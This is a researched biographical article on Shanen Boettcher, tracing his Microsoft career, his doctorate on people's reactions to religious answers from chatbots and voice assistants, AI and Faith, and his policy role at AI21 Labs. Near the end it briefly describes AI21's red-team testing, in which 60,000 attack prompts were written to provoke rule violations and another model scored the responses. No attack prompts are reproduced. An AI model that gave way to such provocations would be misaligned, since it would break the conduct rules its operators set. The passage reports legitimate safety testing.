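# Shanen Boettcher: a career in software, religious studies and AI policy

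## From software products to the study of religion

Shanen Boettcher is a former software manager from Seattle who spent most of his career at Microsoft and then took two degrees in the study of religion. He worked on Windows and Office, and later wrote a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews in Scotland on what happens when people ask machines religious questions. This rare combination has brought him some attention. Podknife's *Shanen Boettcher* (2021), a listing for a podcast interview, mentions his appearance in the New York Times article "Can Silicon Valley Find God?". He belongs to AI and Faith, an interfaith network that brings religious thought into the discussion of AI ethics, and in December 2023 the language-model company AI21 Labs made him its Chief AI Policy Officer.

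Public information about his software career comes mostly from short profiles, a press release and an interview. None gives the dates of his time at Microsoft, and their lists of his jobs differ.

### Before Microsoft

The longest list is in *Shanen Boettcher*, a profile on The Org, a website that publishes companies' organisation charts. It includes a bachelor's degree in economics and international relations from Carroll College but does not specify which one. Two American colleges have used that name. One is in Helena, Montana, and the other, in Waukesha, Wisconsin, became Carroll University in 2008.

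His first job was as a consultant and coder at the consulting firm Accenture. He then worked as a product manager at Netscape Communications and at ePeople, a smaller internet company, though it is unclear which came first. A product manager decides what a product should do and for whom, and works with both the engineers who build it and the people who sell it. Netscape was best known for its web browser, but it also sold server software, which companies used to run their websites and email. According to The Org, Boettcher worked on planning, marketing and program management for the server products.

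Netscape was founded in 1994 and AOL bought it in 1999, so Boettcher most likely worked there in the second half of the 1990s. If so, he worked at Accenture while it was still called Andersen Consulting, the name it used until 2001.

### Four jobs at Microsoft

Most accounts give Boettcher's title at Microsoft as general manager, a senior position below corporate vice president with responsibility for a product area or business unit. The accounts differ on which areas he managed. In the press release announcing his appointment, AI21 (2023) describes him as general manager of product management and marketing for Office and Office 365, and says he also led product planning for several versions of Windows. The Org lists neither job, but does list the Windows Server and Azure businesses in the United States and product management for a unit called the Startup Business Group.

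| Job at Microsoft | Who reports it | Dated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Product planning for several Windows versions | AI21 | He demonstrated Windows Vista in July 2005 |
| Product management and marketing, Office and Office 365 | AI21 | None |
| Windows Server and Azure, United States | The Org | None |
| Startup Business Group | The Org | He held the post in June and July 2013 |

The two lists are compatible. A manager could easily hold four such posts in a decade at a large company, and a press release for a company that sells to businesses has reason to mention Office first. But the lists don't corroborate each other, and each of the two jobs in the middle of the table appears in only one account.

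Boettcher was at Microsoft by the summer of 2005. At the company's annual meeting for financial analysts on 28 July, Will Poole, the senior vice president in charge of Windows for personal computers, called him on stage to demonstrate Windows Vista (Thurrott, *Programming Windows*). The demonstration had a commercial purpose. Windows revenue had risen 6 percent to $12.2 billion over the past year, but Poole told the analysts that many customers found their old software good enough and needed a reason to buy again. Galli (2005), in *Microsoft Sees Strong Sales of Windows XP Starter*, reported from the same meeting that one kind of licensing revenue had fallen 9 percent, largely because customers did not know when new versions would arrive. The timing of the demonstration was also awkward because the test version Microsoft had released the day before lacked most of the features that ordinary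 users would see.

Neither report gives Boettcher's job title or describes what he showed. AI21 credits him with product planning, which normally comes earlier, when planners study customers and help decide what the next version should contain. But Microsoft (2005) had announced in March that one executive, the new corporate vice president Michael Sievert, would take charge of marketing, product management and product planning for Windows on personal computers. Boettcher probably worked in that organisation, although the announcement does not cover the staff under Sievert.

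**Office, and Windows Server and Azure.** The products' launch dates narrow down a little when Boettcher held these posts. Azure, Microsoft's service for renting computing power over the internet, opened to paying customers in 2010, and Office 365, the subscription version of Office, went on sale in 2011. Boettcher was at the Startup Business Group by June 2013, so he worked on Office 365 and Azure either in the three years or so before then or between then and leaving Microsoft. Three years would be a short time for two general manager posts, but he could have held both, and he may have been running Office marketing well before the subscription existed.

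The only clue to what the server job involved is the phrase "in the U.S." in The Org. It suggests that Boettcher was responsible for the business in one country, which would mean working more on sales and marketing than on deciding what the software did.

Boettcher's job in the Startup Business Group is the best documented of his Microsoft jobs, and the only one in which his own statements about a product are on record. IDTechEx's company profile *Microsoft Startup Business Group* describes the unit's task as finding promising technologies, developing them and turning them into products with Microsoft's large divisions. In 2013 the technology was 3D printing, in which a machine builds a solid object from a digital model.

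In Microsoft's *3D printing in Windows 8.1*, a colleague who visited Boettcher's workspace described design drawings on the walls and at least six printers running in the room next door. The team had formed in October 2012 and began by listing the problems with 3D printing on a PC. A user had to create a model in one program, export it in a usable file format, clean it up, prepare it for printing and load it into the printer's own software. The team soon saw that Windows had solved the same problems for paper decades earlier. A word processor can send a page to Windows without being written for a particular printer. Windows puts the page in a queue, and a driver (a small program from the printer's manufacturer) translates it for the machine.

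So the team extended the old system instead of building a new one. It added a category of driver for 3D printers and a programming interface that let any application send a 3D model to be printed. Applications that used the interface would work even with printers released after them. Extending the old system also saved time. Windows 8.1, which included the new feature, came out on 17 October 2013 (eWeek, *Microsoft Releases 3D Printing App*), about a year after the team had started.

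Boettcher had announced the feature on 26 June, the day Microsoft showed it at its Build conference for developers. In *3D printing with Windows*, he promised "a factory on every desktop", a play on Microsoft's old ambition of a PC on every desk, and predicted that desktop manufacturing would change how people make things as desktop publishing had changed how they write. He expected people to print single items, such as a trophy for a daughter's soccer team, a new hinge, or a small part for a refrigerator's salad box. He did not think home printers would displace factories, because mass production would always be cheaper for millions of identical objects. Consumer printers then cost between $800 and $3,000, and he cited a forecast of a $3.1 billion world market by 2016.

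MakerBot, a maker of 3D printers, quoted him in its press release that day as wanting to make 3D printing as easy as creating and printing a Word document. A month later he repeated the comparison in a Microsoft video, where he also likened 3D printers to microwave ovens, "equally disruptive and interesting", according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2013). Households have not taken to 3D printers as they did to microwaves, but the argument shows that he believed at the time that people would adopt an unfamiliar machine if they could operate it through something they already knew.

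A computing student at Georgia Tech, writing in Make's *Why Microsoft’s 3D Printing Rocks*, liked the feature but called Boettcher's post "100 percent devoid of information" on what Microsoft had introduced. That is a bit harsh, since Boettcher did mention plug-and-play support for printers, print jobs sent from applications, and 3D file formats. But the student had a point, because Boettcher had written for people who might buy a printer, and the explanation of how the system worked was in the colleague's post.

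### Where the accounts disagree

Gretchen Huizinga, who interviewed Boettcher for the Beatrice Institute, introduced him as someone who had worked in the Office and Windows groups and "ended in Microsoft Research", bringing inventions to market. The Org does not mention Microsoft Research, the company's research division. Huizinga most likely meant his job in the Startup Business Group, because her description of the work closely matches IDTechEx's description of that group, and the colleague who saw the 3D printers called the place one of Microsoft's "many labs". However, none of these accounts places the group inside Microsoft Research. Boettcher did not correct the introduction, which is weak evidence that it was at least roughly right. Either way, the job he describes in 2013 was product development, and nothing in these accounts suggests that he was a research scientist at Microsoft.

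According to AI and Faith's *Shanen Boettcher*, he spent 25 years in the technology industry, most of them at Microsoft as a general manager in charge of products. His time at Microsoft came to less than 22 years. He joined after working at Netscape, which did not exist before 1994, and by his own account he had stepped back from full-time work before he began his master's degree in 2016. His time at Netscape and ePeople also has to be subtracted from those 22 years. Dated evidence places him at Microsoft only in July 2005 and the summer of 2013. It is undocumented when he joined and when, between 2013 and 2016, he left.

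### The degree at Warwick

Boettcher told the Beatrice Institute that he left full-time work because he and his wife both had big careers in software and one of them needed to take the lead in raising their three sons. He wanted to teach the boys about the world's religions but realised he would first have to learn about them himself, so he looked for a master's programme that covered both the religions and how to teach them.

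None of these reasons involves artificial intelligence or unease about the software he had helped to sell. He called his path to the study of religion "organic and meandering" and warned that it would sound more linear in the telling than it had been.

He took the MA in Religions and Education at the University of Warwick in England. The Org dates his studies there from 2016 to 2019, which agrees with his own statement that the degree took three years. A British master's degree usually takes one year full-time, so he presumably studied part-time.

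Schools in England must teach religious education, which in ordinary state schools means learning about several religions rather than instruction in one. A teacher may have Muslim, Christian, Hindu and non-religious children in the same class and has to present each tradition fairly. England has no single national syllabus for the subject, and local bodies draw up their own. Boettcher was therefore simplifying when he said that Warwick was known for developing the compulsory curriculum. Its reputation comes from its research on how to teach religions in mixed classrooms.

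His account of what he learned there is brief. The programme dealt with the religions themselves and with teaching, and he recalled two problems in particular: how to teach children about religion, and how to teach them about the "big questions" they ask. These are questions that most religions try to answer, and he sorted them roughly by scope:

- Some concern a person's own life and place in the world, such as how to achieve happiness, why there is evil and suffering, what one can do for future generations and whether humans are special.
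- Others are about dealings with other people: how to know right from wrong, and how to treat others.
- The last group reaches beyond ordinary life. How did everything come about? Is there a god? What happens when we die?

For a teacher, starting from questions has a practical advantage over starting from doctrines. The Trinity and karma belong to particular traditions, and a lesson on either may be unfamiliar to pupils from outside them. Anyone can ask what happens after death, and a Christian, a Buddhist and an atheist will each have an answer. The teacher can present these answers together without declaring one of them correct.

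The questions were useful to him again, for the same reason, when he designed his doctoral study, in which people of different faiths and none asked machines questions. He told the Beatrice Institute that he had started from his earlier work and a list of big questions, but did not say whether he had drawn up the list at Warwick or afterwards.

While looking for a master's programme, Boettcher also came into contact with Eric Stoddart, a scholar at St Andrews who writes on surveillance and religion. Boettcher found him "brilliant and fascinating" and kept him in mind as someone to work with on a dissertation. In 2019, after finishing the Warwick degree, he began a doctorate at St Andrews with Stoddart as his adviser.

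## The St Andrews doctorate: putting religious questions to machines

Boettcher's doctoral study looked at how people respond to religious answers from machines. In the summer of 2020, he had 32 people ask chatbots, voice assistants and search engines ten big questions, then interviewed the participants about the answers.

Three accounts outside the thesis describe the study. Boettcher wrote *No Really, Ask Me Anything* for AI and Faith while he was still analysing his transcripts, and later discussed the finished work with the Beatrice Institute. The journalist Linda Kinstler, who took part in the study, described it in *Can Silicon Valley find God?*, her essay for the New York Times. Both writers report what people said in the sessions, but seldom how many said it.

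Eric Stoddart, Boettcher's adviser in the School of Divinity, is a practical theologian, meaning he studies how people live out a religion as well as what it teaches. According to the University of St Andrews, he worked in pastoral ministry in a Scottish Baptist church before becoming an academic, and he is now interested in societies' faith in technology to solve problems in relationships. Boettcher probably finished the doctorate in 2022 or 2023, since he had recently earned it when he spoke to the Beatrice Institute, and by then he had tried the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023.

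His larger aim was an ethical framework for judging AI. He thought it should come from studying people's everyday experience of the technology rather than its source code or its makers' privacy reports and mission statements. Much as a product manager would, he showed people a product, had them score it and asked what they thought. Many of them also gave him ideas for new products.

### From information to knowledge

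*Can AI Reignite Our Faith?*, Genealogies of Modernity's summary of the interview, gives his hypothesis that AI "has the potential to play a significant role" in distributing religious information and in turning it into religious or spiritual knowledge.

In Boettcher's definition, information becomes knowledge when a person makes a decision or takes action because of it. Someone who reads that Buddhists meditate has only information until she acts on it, for example by taking up meditation. Philosophers normally require knowledge to be true, but Boettcher does not. This suits a study that includes both Christians and atheists, whose beliefs about God contradict each other.

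He couldn't watch people change their lives during a session, so he looked for signs that they might. A participant might say that she was going to have a deeper conversation with her family about what they believed, or that she really needed to go back to church. But people often don't do what they tell an interviewer they will do. Boettcher acknowledged this, saying he had seen at most the early stages of the process, and suggested asking the participants later whether they had followed through.

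The hypothesis is also modest. A claim about "potential" would be hard to refute with 32 people who had agreed to talk to machines about religion. Boettcher did leave room for it to fail, because participants could have dismissed the answers as gibberish or said that a machine was the wrong place to look for spirituality.

His other definitions are simpler. Religion is rooted in a group, which provides structure through sacred texts, history and theology. Spirituality is rooted in the individual and is how a person makes meaning out of events in their life, influenced by family, friends and experience. He sees the two as overlapping almost completely. For the study, he defines artificial intelligence as a machine that seems intelligent to the person using it, which let him include his voice assistants even though they read from a script.

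### Two bodies of research and four voices

Boettcher saw a gap between two groups of scholars. Andrea Guzman and others in human-machine communication, which studies how people talk with machines and interpret the exchange, had explored anthropomorphism (treating a machine as if it had human traits, motives or beliefs) and people's tendency to defer to machines. But most of the research he found concerned news, driving directions, weather and the kind of facts people look up on Wikipedia. Theologians had studied how people form worldviews, but they often left out technology or mentioned it only to warn believers away from sources other than scripture and official teaching.

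Some research already existed. Boettcher drew on the work of Heidi Campbell, who has written about religion online for years. In *God(bots) and Authority*, Davis, Cotter and colleagues (2025) cite nearly two decades of work on technology and spiritual practice, though they also call the research underdeveloped.

To describe where religious beliefs come from, he borrowed a scheme from the theologian Helen Cameron and her colleagues, who studied how churches form their beliefs and put them into practice. Their book *Talking About God in Practice* distinguishes four "voices":

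- The normative voice is that of sacred texts and official teaching.
- The formal voice, as Boettcher uses the term, belongs to the religious officials who interpret those texts, such as rabbis, imams and monks. Cameron and her colleagues had academic theologians in mind.
- The espoused voice is a group's own account of what it believes.
- The operant voice is what the group's behaviour reveals. A congregation that espouses hospitality and ignores newcomers has an operant theology too.

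Boettcher raised the idea that AI might be a fifth voice but did not argue for it. He expected Cameron's group to reply that technology is one more outside influence on the operant voice, and he claimed only that it could have an influence. Genealogies of Modernity went further, suggesting that a fifth voice might succeed the four. Boettcher's caution was sensible because the machines he tested repeated text from religious websites, which is mostly normative and formal material delivered in a new way. The case is stronger for calling a large language model a separate voice, since it composes its own answers after training on huge amounts of text.

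### How the sessions worked

The participants were Jews, Christians, Muslims, Buddhists, Hindus and "nones", people with no religious affiliation. If the six groups were about equal in size, each had five or six members. Boettcher called the last group atheists in the interview, but Kinstler reports that several came from religious families and had no practice of their own, so "nones" seems the safer term.

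Each participant met Boettcher by video and put the same ten questions to what he called AI entities: voice assistants, a web chatbot, a text-message chatbot and internet search. Participants asked each entity only one or two of the questions, because asking all ten on every device would have taken too long.

He collected the answers beforehand from websites that claimed to represent each worldview. About 60 to 70 percent of the answers each participant heard matched their own affiliation. A Christian, for example, would hear six or seven Christian answers, a couple from other religions and perhaps one from a non-religious perspective. He included the mismatched answers to find out what happens when a machine contradicts a person's beliefs. Participants rated the answers from 1 to 7, and afterwards he talked with each participant for an hour or two.

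Kinstler, who describes herself as Jewish and only occasionally observant, sat at her computer 800 miles from Boettcher's home in Seattle and asked his Amazon device whether humans are special among living things. Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, had trouble reaching his script and first gave its stock reply that it wasn't sure. After Boettcher coaxed it, it gave the prepared answer that animals, plants and even inanimate objects have souls, but the divine essence of the human soul sets people above the rest. Kinstler gave this a 3 because she doubted that humans should be set above other living things. Later she asked a Google Home device how she should treat others, and she gave high marks to its reply, the Golden Rule.

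She scored the answers according to her own opinions, marking down one she doubted and marking up one that hardly anyone disputes. She would probably have done the same if she had read both in a book. To separate the effect of the machine from the effect of the words, Boettcher would have needed to give some participants the same answers on paper or through a person. Neither he nor Kinstler mentions such a comparison.

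### Anthropomorphism and memories

Boettcher expected people to treat the machines as human, and they did so even more than he had anticipated. Some tried to work out who was behind the answers, although he had clearly told participants that he had created the simulation himself. He heard the reasoning, for example, that an answer from an Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, came from Amazon, so its founder Jeff Bezos probably believed it, and that it made sense because people at Amazon are very logical. Google's device drew similar comments about Google.

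His scripts probably encouraged some participants to respond to the devices as they would to a person. The Alexa answer that Kinstler heard included the words "I believe", and the Google device called her by name and told her what "we" try to do. The remarks about Bezos are harder to explain this way, because these participants knew who had supplied the answers and still credited them to someone else. In his AI and Faith article, Boettcher reported that people who already trusted a device such as Alexa felt more positive about the exchange, while those who distrusted a device also distrusted what it told them.

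Boettcher had not expected the answers to bring back memories. Participants in every religious group said that a grandmother used to say the same thing, or that a father always talked about it, and they often became emotional if the relative had died. He took this as a warning, because he thought people in this state were open to influence.

Boettcher told Kinstler that the nones became emotional more readily than the others. Several found themselves thinking about childhood when they encountered the religious language they had grown up with, and he read this as something like longing: "There's something that is wanted here." He may be right, but unfamiliarity alone could account for much of the difference, since a practising Christian may hear such phrases every week and someone who left the church at fifteen may not have heard them for decades. The group was also so small that two or three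 people could have created the pattern.

Later research with a much larger sample makes it less clear that emotion leads to influence. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, 2026) reports two preregistered studies with 695 Americans, in which more religious people were more open to seeking moral advice from AI. Moral advice isn't the same as an answer about the afterlife, and nobody measured emotion and openness in the same people. Still, if strong feeling made people receptive in general, one would expect the nones to be more open.

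### Deference, and freedom from judgement

Participants also tended to assume the answers were right. They reasoned that an answer must have come from somewhere, that someone had thought it through, and that they themselves might just not fully understand it. Boettcher compared this to settling an argument over who holds a record by looking it up.

The study's design might explain some of the apparent deference, because most of the answers agreed with the participant's own religion, and accepting what you already believe is not deference. The three or four mismatched answers are a better test. Boettcher reports that people did not find them offensive, and that some looked for a reason they had received them, as people do with a horoscope, perhaps that they had doubts in that area. That does look like deference, at least for those participants. Others may have been polite because Boettcher,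 who was asking for their reactions, had built the system. Kinstler had no trouble giving Alexa a 3.

Later studies have found both trust and suspicion. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), a poll by a company that researches faith in America, one in three US adults said AI's spiritual guidance was as trustworthy as a pastor's, but 83 percent of practising Christians worried that AI would misinterpret scripture. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found a similar division in online discussions. Some users treated a chatbot as a logical authority for testing religious doctrines, while others told them to turn to God, scripture and human counsel instead.

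In his early article, Boettcher was most hopeful about the finding that people felt more comfortable asking a machine about religion because it would not judge them. They knew that companies track what they do online, but the conversation felt private anyway. Several wanted to put the device into "Buddha mode" or "Jesus mode" and ask it things they would hesitate to ask a Buddhist or a Christian. Boettcher linked this to research on the topics people avoid in conversation, including a study by Marcel Harper, which found that religious people were often reluctant to discuss religion with the non-religious. He thought chatbots might therefore be useful in religious education, counselling and missionary work.

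The sessions didn't test this very directly, because participants asked questions from Boettcher's list while he was on the video call. They weren't choosing an embarrassing question themselves, and they weren't alone with the machine. When they said that a machine would make such questions easier to ask, they were partly predicting their own behaviour.

Later work gives the prediction some support. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks described preliminary tests in which a significant number of people were happy to discuss spiritual issues with a computer, whether the replies came from a GPT model or a hidden human. In the 2026 study *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, one woman expected to share things with one of the AI tools that she found difficult to tell other people. But many participants doubted that AI could stay impartial, and one feared that even small shifts in what it generated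 could have "cult-like influences" on prayer.

Feeling safe with a machine is also different from valuing what it offers. In *Summoning an angel*, Patryas (2025) argues that people may confess to an AI what they are too ashamed to tell anyone else, but also describes a trial on the mental health platform Koko. Users rated messages written with AI's help highly until they learned that AI was involved, and then their trust fell.

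### Voices and devices

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and robotics, had led Boettcher to consider whether a male voice might carry more weight with Jews, Christians and Muslims, who have mostly heard male voices in their scriptures and from their clergy. Male and female participants of every background disliked male voices, finding them too authoritative, bossy or dictatorial.

Boettcher's explanation was that people want these devices to be helpers and hold stereotypes about which sex does the helping. His interviewer, Gretchen Huizinga, suggested that people might have got used to the female voices that companies chose as defaults. The study can't settle which explanation is right. Boettcher also pointed out how odd it was that people wanted a subordinate voice and then deferred to what it told them.

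Participants preferred the phone to the other devices, and they found plain text messages both the most useful and the most intimate way to talk. They associated computers with work. They disagreed sharply about home speakers, which many distrusted as surveillance devices, although phones have microphones too. Muslim participants thought a phone could help them keep up the five daily prayers, even at work. These preferences are plausible, but each person tried a given device with only one or two questions, and some questions were more personal than others. Much of what people said about phones and speakers must have come from using them before the study.

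### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after the sessions. Boettcher's machines gave prepared answers to ten questions, whereas a chatbot built on a large language model will take any question and any number of follow-ups. He told the Beatrice Institute that this freedom was new, and predicted that people would go deeper and feel safer than before. He also expected people to defer more to the machine's answers. A page of search results shows its sources, ranking and advertisements, while a single block of text can feel like "the answer".

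People also ask about different things when they choose their own questions. *Ansari* (2026) describes an Islamic AI assistant of that name and what its users wanted from it, based on a random sample of 10,000 conversations and a topical analysis of 22,081 threads. Questions about religious practice and requests for pastoral help were far more common than would be expected if people used it only to look up facts. Boettcher's Muslim participants had already hinted at this when they talked about prayer times.

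Errors are more serious when the question is practical. According to *Ansari*, ChatGPT was still recommending in the middle of 2025 that Muslims wash their knees during the ablution before prayer. No Qur'anic verse, hadith (a report of the Prophet's words or deeds) or school of Islamic law mentions this step. By Boettcher's definition, a Muslim who followed this advice would have turned the information into knowledge.

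*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found a general lack of religion in language models' answers to everyday moral dilemmas. Boettcher's participants always heard an answer from a particular worldview, so his findings apply more directly to chatbots built for a religion than to general-purpose ones. There are now many religious chatbots. Davis and colleagues found that developers present them as assistants, as avatars of a religious figure, or as angels with access to higher knowledge. The avatars are more or less the "Jesus mode" that Boettcher's participants had asked for. Demand for them may be limited, though. Barna found in 2026 that nearly half of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth, but that asking it about faith ranked near the bottom of what they used it for.

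## AI and Faith, and the return to industry in AI policy

David Brenner, a retired Seattle lawyer, founded AI and Faith in 2017, while Boettcher was studying at Warwick. According to Kinstler, Brenner was an elder at a Presbyterian church and came across James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* in the church library. Barrat argues that humans will struggle against AI and may die out. Startled, Brenner read everything he could find on the subject, including Yuval Noah Harari's *Homo Deus*, which imagines a "data religion" replacing humanism and spirituality. He found that vision false and blasphemous, but he wanted a group that would build ties with the technology industry.

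He recruited his first members from nearby congregations and companies. When he approached two large mosques in the Seattle area, he found that many of their members already knew more about the harms of AI than he did. By 2021 the network had almost 80 members, including executives, AI researchers, theologians and clergy. Many lived around Seattle, others as far away as Istanbul and Nairobi. They opposed using AI to increase surveillance and inequality, but Kinstler found that they had no rigid policy goals and no prescriptions for how to build AI. This probably made it easier for people of different religions to join, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the network has succeeded.

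AI and Faith has nearly tripled in size since then. Its directory, *Our Experts*, listed 223 people in August 2026. Brenner now chairs the board, and the executive director is Greg Cootsona, who lectures in comparative religion at California State University, Chico. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* describes a joint project in which the network and a think tank are preparing a curriculum that religious leaders can use to teach their communities how AI affects society and daily life.

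Technology companies have also become more willing to listen to religious leaders. Kinstler had described an industry where believers kept quiet about their faith at work. In May 2026, AP (2026) reported that representatives of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI had met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the meeting, so it is not evidence of AI and Faith's influence.

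Boettcher seems to have contributed to the network mostly as a researcher and writer. Kinstler calls him a founding member and AI and Faith calls him a "Founding Expert", but neither says when he joined. His profile on AI and Faith's website credits him with bringing an interfaith perspective. That fits his training, since he had studied several religions, while many other members are pastors or theologians who work within one. The directory now lists him as a research fellow in ethics and product development.

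### Hopes and a warning

In his article for AI and Faith, Boettcher began his argument for religious chatbots with research on the subjects people avoid. He cited a 2004 study by René Dailey and Nicholas Palomares, which found that people avoid fewer topics in close relationships. He also cited Alan Mikkelson and Colin Hesse, who found that talking about religion is less risky for two people who know they have similar beliefs. Neither closeness nor shared belief helps someone who is curious about a religion that none of their friends practise, but a machine might, because the user can't offend it and has no friendship to lose. Boettcher also wrote that his participants were more cooperative and forgiving than they might have been with a person, perhaps because they felt no need to compete with the machine or prove it wrong.

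He had in mind uses in teaching, counselling and missionary work, which need different kinds of evidence. The study supports the educational use best, because a student who asks about karma mainly needs an accurate and fair answer. Someone who seeks counselling after a death needs much more than that, and a session with ten set questions can't show whether a chatbot would provide it.

By 2023 Boettcher also had advice for religious leaders, which he gave in an interview published as Beatrice Institute's *Transcript for Episode 78*. He said that religious organisations had largely failed when they tried to restrict access to information and technology, and that steering people away from AI would fail too, pointing to how quickly ChatGPT had spread. He advised leaders to find out how their faith appears online and then provide their own AI experiences.

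He gave no examples of failed restrictions, but his practical point is good. While preparing his study, he had found it easier to assemble answers for some faiths than for others. Anyone who builds a general chatbot is likely to have the same problem, and a religion with little good material online may be represented by whatever its critics or its most active members have written. Boettcher believed at the time that ChatGPT mostly avoided religious questions. Huizinga, his interviewer, had asked it about the Gospel and received what she considered a solid Christian answer. If anything, her experience supports his advice, because it suggests that people could already learn about religion from ChatGPT without the churches' help.

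Boettcher had already given this warning in 2021. With his participants' emotional reactions in mind, he told Kinstler that "this isn't an area that we want to let algorithms just run", choosing what to show people based on whether they click on the advertisements beside it. An advertising business earns more when people keep clicking. If a passage of scripture reminds a man of his dead father, he may well keep clicking, whether or not it does him any good.

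Both the hopes and the warning rest on the observation that people open up to machines. People who don't feel judged will ask questions they would never ask a neighbour, and for the same reason they may be less guarded about the answers. Boettcher told the Beatrice Institute that for anyone who wanted to guide people or manipulate them, "this would be a place of great power".

So a lot depends on who runs the machine and what they want from the user. Boettcher was clear about advertisers but said less about religious bodies, which have their own aims. A missionary chatbot is designed to change what people believe, and Huizinga remarked that a potential cult leader would find Boettcher's results very interesting. Boettcher offered no test for telling guidance from manipulation, though religious leaders who followed his advice would need one.

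Scholars and clergy do not seem to have replied to these proposals directly, but Huizinga had two doubts. One, which she did not pursue, was about privacy, since people were confiding in machines that store what is said to them.

Her other doubt was about prayer. She believes God holds a lot back from humanity, whereas a chatbot answers at once, which takes away some of the mystery. Boettcher replied by talking about ritual, saying that many people find holding a sacred book adds something to prayer that reading the same text on a screen does not. He wondered whether this was only because books have been around much longer than phones. That doesn't really answer her, because people could get used to praying with a phone and still lose what she values in waiting.

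Paul Taylor, a California pastor and another founding member of AI and Faith, was uneasy about a much simpler use. He told Kinstler that he had ordered his Amazon Echo to turn on the lights and then realised he had repeated God's first command in the Bible. He wondered whether this was affecting his soul, but said he didn't know. The network's joint project is also cautious. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* mentions the risk of "placing undue hope in systems we do not fully understand".

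### Guidelines for startups

When Huizinga asked what he would do next, Boettcher said he was still working it out. He mentioned teaching, going back to his participants, and studying how technology affects religious memories, perhaps in people with dementia. But he was already spending a lot of time with Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit group of technology investors and executives, on guidelines for startups that develop AI. Huizinga may have meant this work when she introduced him as "consulting for labs".

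Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* explains that many groups were writing principles for AI, but none focused enough on startups, and startups weren't adopting them. The organisation therefore set out to write a protocol, a practical guide for startups and their investors. Investors matter because even a company with ten employees, which is unlikely to have an ethics department, has to answer to them.

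The guidelines came out on 14 November 2023, at an event in San Francisco with the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reported that 35 investors had signed, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital. The signatories committed to five things:

- getting the whole organisation to support responsible AI
- being transparent about how they build their systems
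- forecasting risks and benefits
- auditing and testing products
- making continual improvements

All of this is voluntary. The organisation had consulted the Commerce Department and outside experts, according to Government Technology's *Tech leaders release AI safety principles with federal backing*, which calls the principles "broad-strokes". Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance* explains that the accompanying protocol gives more detail on how to carry them out.

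Boettcher told the Beatrice Institute that the guidelines would help startups think early about their business models, their data and possible biases. His point about business models fits his warning about advertising, since a company that depends on clicks from the start will find it expensive to change later. The five headings do not include business models, although a company could consider them when it forecasts risks.

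It is unclear how much of the text he wrote. He spoke of what "we" were creating, and AI21 later credited him with experience in "ethical technology development" at the organisation, but neither statement gives him a title there or links him to a particular passage.

### AI21 Labs

AI21 Labs announced his appointment as Chief AI Policy Officer on 20 December 2023, five weeks after the launch in San Francisco. Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen had founded the Israeli company in 2017. It sold language models to businesses and a writing assistant, Wordtune, to the public. It had just closed a $208 million funding round and was expanding its sales to large companies.

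AI21 said Boettcher would oversee the responsible use of AI at the company and help put its guiding principles into practice. Goshen, the co-chief executive, also expected him to help the company understand what customers needed. "Policy" here seems to have meant mainly the company's own rules and those of its customers. In the press release, Boettcher spoke about productivity and "safe, reliable, and tailor-made" models. Neither religion nor his doctorate appears in the announcement. AI21 added in its own post about the appointment that he had recently co-authored a white paper on AI for company boards.

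*Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*, which has no named author, is the most detailed document on model behaviour from his time at AI21. Many customers had shown the company their codes of conduct for employees and asked for a model that would follow them. AI21 wrote 60 rules, which it calls tenets, and organised them under the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each rule is an instruction to the model to reject a type of request, because its researchers got the best results from short rules about what to avoid.

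To test the models, researchers prepared 1,000 "attack prompts" for each rule, 60,000 in all, designed to provoke a violation. Another language model scored each response from 1, for clear compliance, to 10, for an extreme violation. AI21 used the good responses as positive examples in further training. Human reviewers checked the bad ones, which became negative examples.

Several of the rules cover behaviour that Boettcher had studied. The model should not appear to be human, suggest that it has feelings or is building a relationship with the user, or claim to know more than people do. These are sensible precautions against users anthropomorphising the model or deferring to it. Boettcher may have influenced them, but AI21 doesn't say so, and other people who think about chatbots have had the same worries.

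The models were worst at following this group of rules. AI21 wanted an average score of no more than 5 with a standing instruction added to every prompt. The larger of its two Jamba 1.5 models averaged 5.06 overall, but 5.67 on the transparency rules, which include those on seeming human. The smaller model did about the same. The prompts were deliberate attacks, so ordinary users would presumably see fewer violations, but the scores suggest that getting a model to follow a rule against seeming human is harder than writing one.

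Boettcher probably wrote the OECD AI blog post about this work, *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*. The OECD lists him as a contributor to the blog, and the post is written in the first person by someone who builds AI at AI21 and belongs to the OECD's expert group on risk and accountability. The blog's index page, *AI Risk & Accountability*, dates the post to 19 December 2024. The post compares the rules to an employee code of conduct, which makes errors easier to identify and correct. It also credits Haize Labs, an AI safety company, with the attack prompts and the testing.

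The post is more optimistic than the company's own figures. It describes repeating the process until no response scored above 5, but the average was 5.06, so some responses must have scored higher. Later rounds of training may have removed them, or the post may describe the goal rather than the result.

In its April 2025 submission to the OECD about its own practices, AI21 (2025) said that it hired outside firms to test its models but had no programme that rewarded people for reporting flaws. Some of its answers are thin. When asked what research it was pursuing to reduce social and environmental risks, the company repeated a passage about its 60 rules from its answer on data quality.

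AI21 gave more information to Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, it disclosed that it had trained its models on about 1,500 processors and paid its data annotators in Israel between $60,000 and $150,000 a year. It did not disclose how much computing the training used or how long it took. As policy chief, Boettcher may well have worked on both reports, but there is no public evidence that he did.

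### His position in 2026

The latest evidence that Boettcher worked at AI21 is his contributor page on the OECD's website, which still listed him as Chief AI Policy Officer in December 2025. The page is undated, so he could have left before then.

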